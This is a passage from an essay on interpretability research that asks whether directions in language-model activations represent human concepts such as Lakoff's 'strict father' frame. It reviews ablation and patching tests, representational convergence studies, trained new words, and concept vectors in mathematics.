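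To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and see whether the model gets worse at tasks that need it. If Llama-3-8B relies on a direction when it rates how strongly a text evokes the strict father, ablating that direction should lower the ratings without affecting the model's ability to identify the characters in the story. Asghari and Nenno did not try this with coordinate 133.

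The last condition separates representations from mere traces. Wet pavement carries information about rain, but if someone has just washed the street, the pavement isn't mistaken. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is. To test whether an activation can be wrong in this way, researchers copy the relevant information from one text's activation into another's. Say a story about a gentle father scores −1 along the direction $v$ and a strict one scores 2. Then

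$$h' = h_{\text{gentle}} + 3v$$

gives the gentle story the strict score. If the model now expects this father to ground his daughter for spilling a drink, it has misrepresented the story.

Even if a direction passes all three tests, it may still be unclear what it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the brain state that dogs normally trigger, the state might represent dogs and be wrong this time, or represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be right. Similarly, a strict father direction might score high for a harsh football coach. The score could be an error, or it could be correct because the direction represents anyone who punishes. It could even support Lakoff's view that people extend the father's authority to other leaders. Copying the score from one text to another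 can't show which of these explanations is right.

According to a family of theories called teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from its history. In the classic versions that history is evolutionary, which would rule out language models. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also create functions. Training kept the direction because it helped predict text, so its function might be to indicate strictness, or only to indicate which words tend to follow. They suggest looking at what later parts of the network do with the direction. If those parts use it to predict both punishments in stories and appeals to self-reliance in speeches about welfare, Lakoff's frame is a better candidate for its content than angry fathers are.

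### Does sensible conversation require human concepts?

Asghari and Nenno observe that models converse in ways people find meaningful. They write that this may be because the models' internal representations capture concepts that are meaningful to humans. If a model responds differently to strict and gentle fathers, its activations must differ somehow, but the difference might be only a collection of small regularities.

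In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały looked for evidence of something more organised. They asked seven models about an imaginary world of sentient flat shapes, where shapes with fewer angles get into the Highest Council more easily and no shape chooses its angles. The models had to explain how to make this world just according to John Rawls or Robert Nozick. Rawls allows inequalities only if opportunities are fair and the worst-off benefit most. Nozick accepts any inequality that arises without violating anyone's rights. The researchers first checked that passages by both philosophers were familiar to the four models whose word probabilities they could measure. They then graded the answers as they would students' essays.

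Five of the seven models applied Rawls's theory correctly, and four applied Nozick's correctly. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, did best. It suggested that Rawls might accept a council of triangles and squares if its decisions improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons. Llama-3.1-8B attributed one of Rawls's principles to Nozick. Gemma-2-27B recalled Nozick's theory only partly but applied it correctly, so a model may not need to be able to recite a theory to apply it.

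No model could have memorised an essay on justice among triangles, so the good answers required some transfer. Asghari and Biały concede that the philosophers' names and phrases such as "less angles" could have prompted the models to repeat familiar arguments with shapes in place of people, but they doubt that this explains QwQ's more creative passages. They also admit that a conversational style can make an answer seem more thoughtful. The test used a single scenario and models from 2024. Current models would probably get better grades, but even perfect answers wouldn't show how a model produced them. For example, small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learn different algorithms from different random starts, yet give the same answers. Asghari and Biały therefore plan to look inside the models next.

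### Are models converging on the same representations?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learned from different kinds of data. If some distinctions describe reality better than others, people and models might both arrive at them.

The main evidence compares vision models that process images with language models that process the captions. For $m$ pairs of images and captions, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model $A$. The overlap between models $A$ and $B$ is

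$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\big|.$$

If two of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, $s$ is 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grows with the language model's ability, as do measures that compare all the distances at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Activations with more coordinates raise CKA even between unrelated models. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recorded the score $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

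$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of models, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

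In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reopened the question about distances. The best match that chance can produce among all the layers rises with the effective number of dimensions in a model's activations. The correction for chance can therefore subtract more from larger models and remove a trend that exists at individual layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction.

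Shi and colleagues also help explain why another group found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger collections. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent of 1,000 items but the nearest 0.01 percent of 100,000, so the same measure becomes a much finer test. When $k$, the number of neighbours, grew with the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

The scale at which models are compared matters for frames too. Two models might both group family stories together but differ on whether a strict father story is closer to a gentle father story or to a speech against welfare. Only a match at that finer scale would be relevant to Lakoff's theory. The main comparisons used captioned images and videos, not political texts.

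Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Untrained networks may resemble each other simply because they receive the same texts and have not yet changed them much, so the comparison is weaker evidence against learned convergence than it first appears. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* also argues that a permissive definition of "the same representation" can make convergence nearly trivial. For example, with 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear formula can usually convert one model's activations into another's exactly, whatever either model has learned.

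*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what models converge to. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between models can't settle this, because two models can organise their inputs similarly without either representing the structure of reality. For human concepts, it may be enough that language models learn from text people wrote, so the structure they share probably reflects distinctions people make in writing. That is a reason to try human concepts first, though it doesn't favour Lakoff's account of those distinctions over anyone else's.

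### Do human terms help people predict what a model will do?

A description of a network can be useful even if it leaves out most of the detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, arguing that a good explanation is much shorter than the observations it covers and lets people predict new ones. For example, the sentence "This direction makes the model favour care over authority" replaces thousands of numbers.

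A description in human concepts can also be tested and found wrong, which is an advantage. When Yu and colleagues steered models from authority towards care, the answers about values mostly shifted as Schwartz's theory predicts, but only a few models described themselves as more liberal. "Care" is therefore accurate in part as a label for these directions, but it also leads people to expect a change in political self-description that usually doesn't occur.

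Prediction alone can't show that the description matches the mechanism. Astronomers long predicted planets' positions using combinations of circles that the planets do not follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, someone might explain a model's stories by claiming that its middle layers combine signs of authority and discipline into a frame, and that later layers use this frame to derive a punishment. That explanation would be wrong if the network went straight from "late for dinner" to "grounded", even if the stories always ended in punishment.

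Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on their purpose, without asking which is the real mechanism. Similarly, a political scientist who wants to know how a model will discuss prisons may need Lakoff's vocabulary, while an engineer repairing an attention head may have no use for it. Some descriptions are still better than others for a given purpose, and one can check, for example, whether Lakoff's "strict father" predicts more than "approves of punishment" does.

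### Do researchers find only what they look for?

In most of the experiments on ideology, morality and frames, researchers chose a concept and labelled the texts, so the method had to return some direction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, call this confirmation bias, because people like to find human-like things in machines. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has described.

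Methods without labels only partly avoid the problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that sparse autoencoders assume that a network's concepts are directions and that few of them are active at once. People then read and name the results.

The objection that researchers find only what they look for applies more to a concept's name than to its predicted relations with other concepts. Yu and colleagues were bound to get five moral directions, but they did not find the two clusters that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, although they looked for them too.

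A harder problem arises if models have concepts that no one would think to look for. Hewitt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people, so they don't think convergence will remove the need for new words.

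They propose to create such words inside the model. A new word $w$ gets its own list of numbers $E_w$, and training adjusts only that list:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request that contains the word, $y_c$ is an answer that fits its intended meaning, and $y_r$ is an answer that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is more likely to give $y_c$ than $y_r$. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves as before unless someone uses the word.

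In one experiment, the new word meant "different from your earlier answers". A Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses its chance of having found the right number was about 20 percent. Random guessing would reach $1-(8/9)^{10}$, or 69 percent, after 10 guesses. With the word in the request, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

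That experiment used a concept people already have. The researchers also tried to capture one of the model's own by training a word for answers that Gemma rates highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The researchers thought the word meant roughly effusive, richly worded answers, as opposed to refusals, so ordinary English could approximate the concept. The word may still be a more precise way to ask for such answers, but the chess experiment is much better evidence for concepts that people lack.

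Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider whether some machine concepts are "alien", meaning that humans could never understand them. They conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters for a model's behaviour, but they give no argument for this and ask others to prove or refute it. The grandmasters' success shows only that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts. For frames, a more ordinary mismatch seems more likely, such as a direction that combines sternness, old-fashioned prose and approval of punishment. English can describe that mixture, but "strict father" would be a misleading name for it.

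### How much do word statistics already explain?

A direction may also reflect little more than which words occur in the texts. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, tested this in mathematics, where the relations between concepts are exact and can be established without annotators. For example, every square is a rectangle, but not the reverse.

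Gangloff asked Llama-3.1-8B to write texts that each used one of 201 mathematical concepts without naming it. Each concept's vector is the average activation at the end of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. For comparison, Gangloff built vectors in the same way from weighted word counts. Yu and colleagues' moral directions are also differences between averages.

With concept vectors from four models, a text about a concept outscored a text about another concept 72 to 79 percent of the time. With word counts, it did so 98 percent of the time. The concept vectors also reflected how closely concepts are related, but this disappeared once Gangloff removed what the word counts could explain. Neither kind of vector showed which of two related concepts includes the other.

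The models themselves had this information. Gangloff trained a probe on statements that an object belongs to a class, and tested it on classes it had not seen. The false statements were near misses, in which the object belongs to a broader class but not to the one named, like a rectangle that isn't a square. The probe ranked true statements above near misses about 85 percent of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. Word counts did little better than chance at best. Gangloff also built a different kind of concept vector from the activations at an object's name in questions about it, and this too distinguished members of a class from non-members well.

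So the word-statistics objection applies to a common way of making concept vectors, not to the idea that models represent concepts. The comparison of 98 percent with 72 to 79 also puts the models at some disadvantage, because the word counts cover a whole text, while the activation at its last token mainly has to help predict the next word and needn't summarise everything before it.

In Lakoff's theory, the two family models also rank the same values differently. A vector that reflects only which ideas occur together could place strength and nurturance near both frames and miss the difference in ranking. Steering might not reveal this failure, because its effect varies between concepts. Gangloff found that adding mathematical concept vectors hardly changed what models wrote, although the models clearly had the concepts. The vectors for emotions were much more closely aligned with the directions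 that make a model write the emotion's name. Frames probably fall in between, since they affect both the tone of a text and its reasoning.

### Are frames the wrong kind of thing to look for in a network?

A sociologist might object that looking for a frame inside a model is a mistake from the start. For Goffman, a frame settles what is going on in a situation. Whether two people on the ground are fighting or rehearsing depends on how they and others treat the event, and no part of one participant's brain contains that arrangement. On this view, Llama-3 can't contain a frame either, since it isn't even present in the situation.

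But Goffman's frames are also schemata that individuals use to interpret events, and a model could have some counterpart of these. It has to treat Mr. Johnson's threat as part of a story, not as a threat to the user. Researchers can study how it does that without claiming to have found the whole social arrangement in its activations.

Lakoff's work suggests an objection. He traces many moral metaphors to physical experience, such as being strong or standing upright, and a text model has no body or parents. Asghari and Biały discuss a related argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, defined as a relation between language and something outside it. Asghari and Biały reply that some models now also learn from images and that most receive feedback after their initial training. Neither is much like growing up in a family,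 and they cite evidence that adding images improves language learning only slightly.

The objection is a good reason not to say that Llama-3 holds the strict father frame as a parent does, but it has less force against the claim that Llama-3 can detect the frame in what people write. A person blind from birth can learn which things people call red and what they tend to say about them. A model has plenty of access to texts, which Entman listed as one of the places where frames are found.

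### What would change people's minds?

These arguments leave room for at least three positions on a direction that someone has named "strict father".

| Position | What it predicts | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist: the model has the concept | The model uses the same direction to recognise the frame, write it and reason with it | Each task depends on a different direction, or another content fits new texts better |
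| Pragmatist: the concept is a useful summary | Lakoff's theory predicts the model's behaviour in some range of cases | Simpler descriptions, such as word counts, predict it equally well |
| Sceptic: the description misleads | People who rely on the name expect effects that don't occur | The name leads to correct predictions about unfamiliar texts |

A realist should care most about ablation. If removing the direction stopped a model from recognising strict father arguments about prisons but left it able to write them, the single concept would start to look like two skills. A pragmatist could accept that result and keep using the name for recognition. To persuade a pragmatist to become a realist, researchers would have to show that the network's internal steps match the theory as well as its outputs do.

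Whether a direction represents a frame may be a matter of degree. Williams and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein that an internal state can be more or less like a belief, depending on how fully it meets several requirements. Similarly, a direction might carry good information about a frame but affect only some of the model's answers and be easy to confuse with a general concern for order.

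Sceptics and pragmatists disagree about whether a name like "strict father" helps people predict what steering along a direction will do, and an experiment could test this. Researchers could give one group the name and a page about Lakoff's theory, and another group only the 20 texts that score highest along the direction. Both groups would predict, for 50 new questions, which of two answers steering makes more likely. Guessing would get about 25 right. If the group with the name did clearly better, a sceptic should concede that the name helps. If it did worse, especially if its members were confident about the questions they got wrong, a pragmatist should give up the name.
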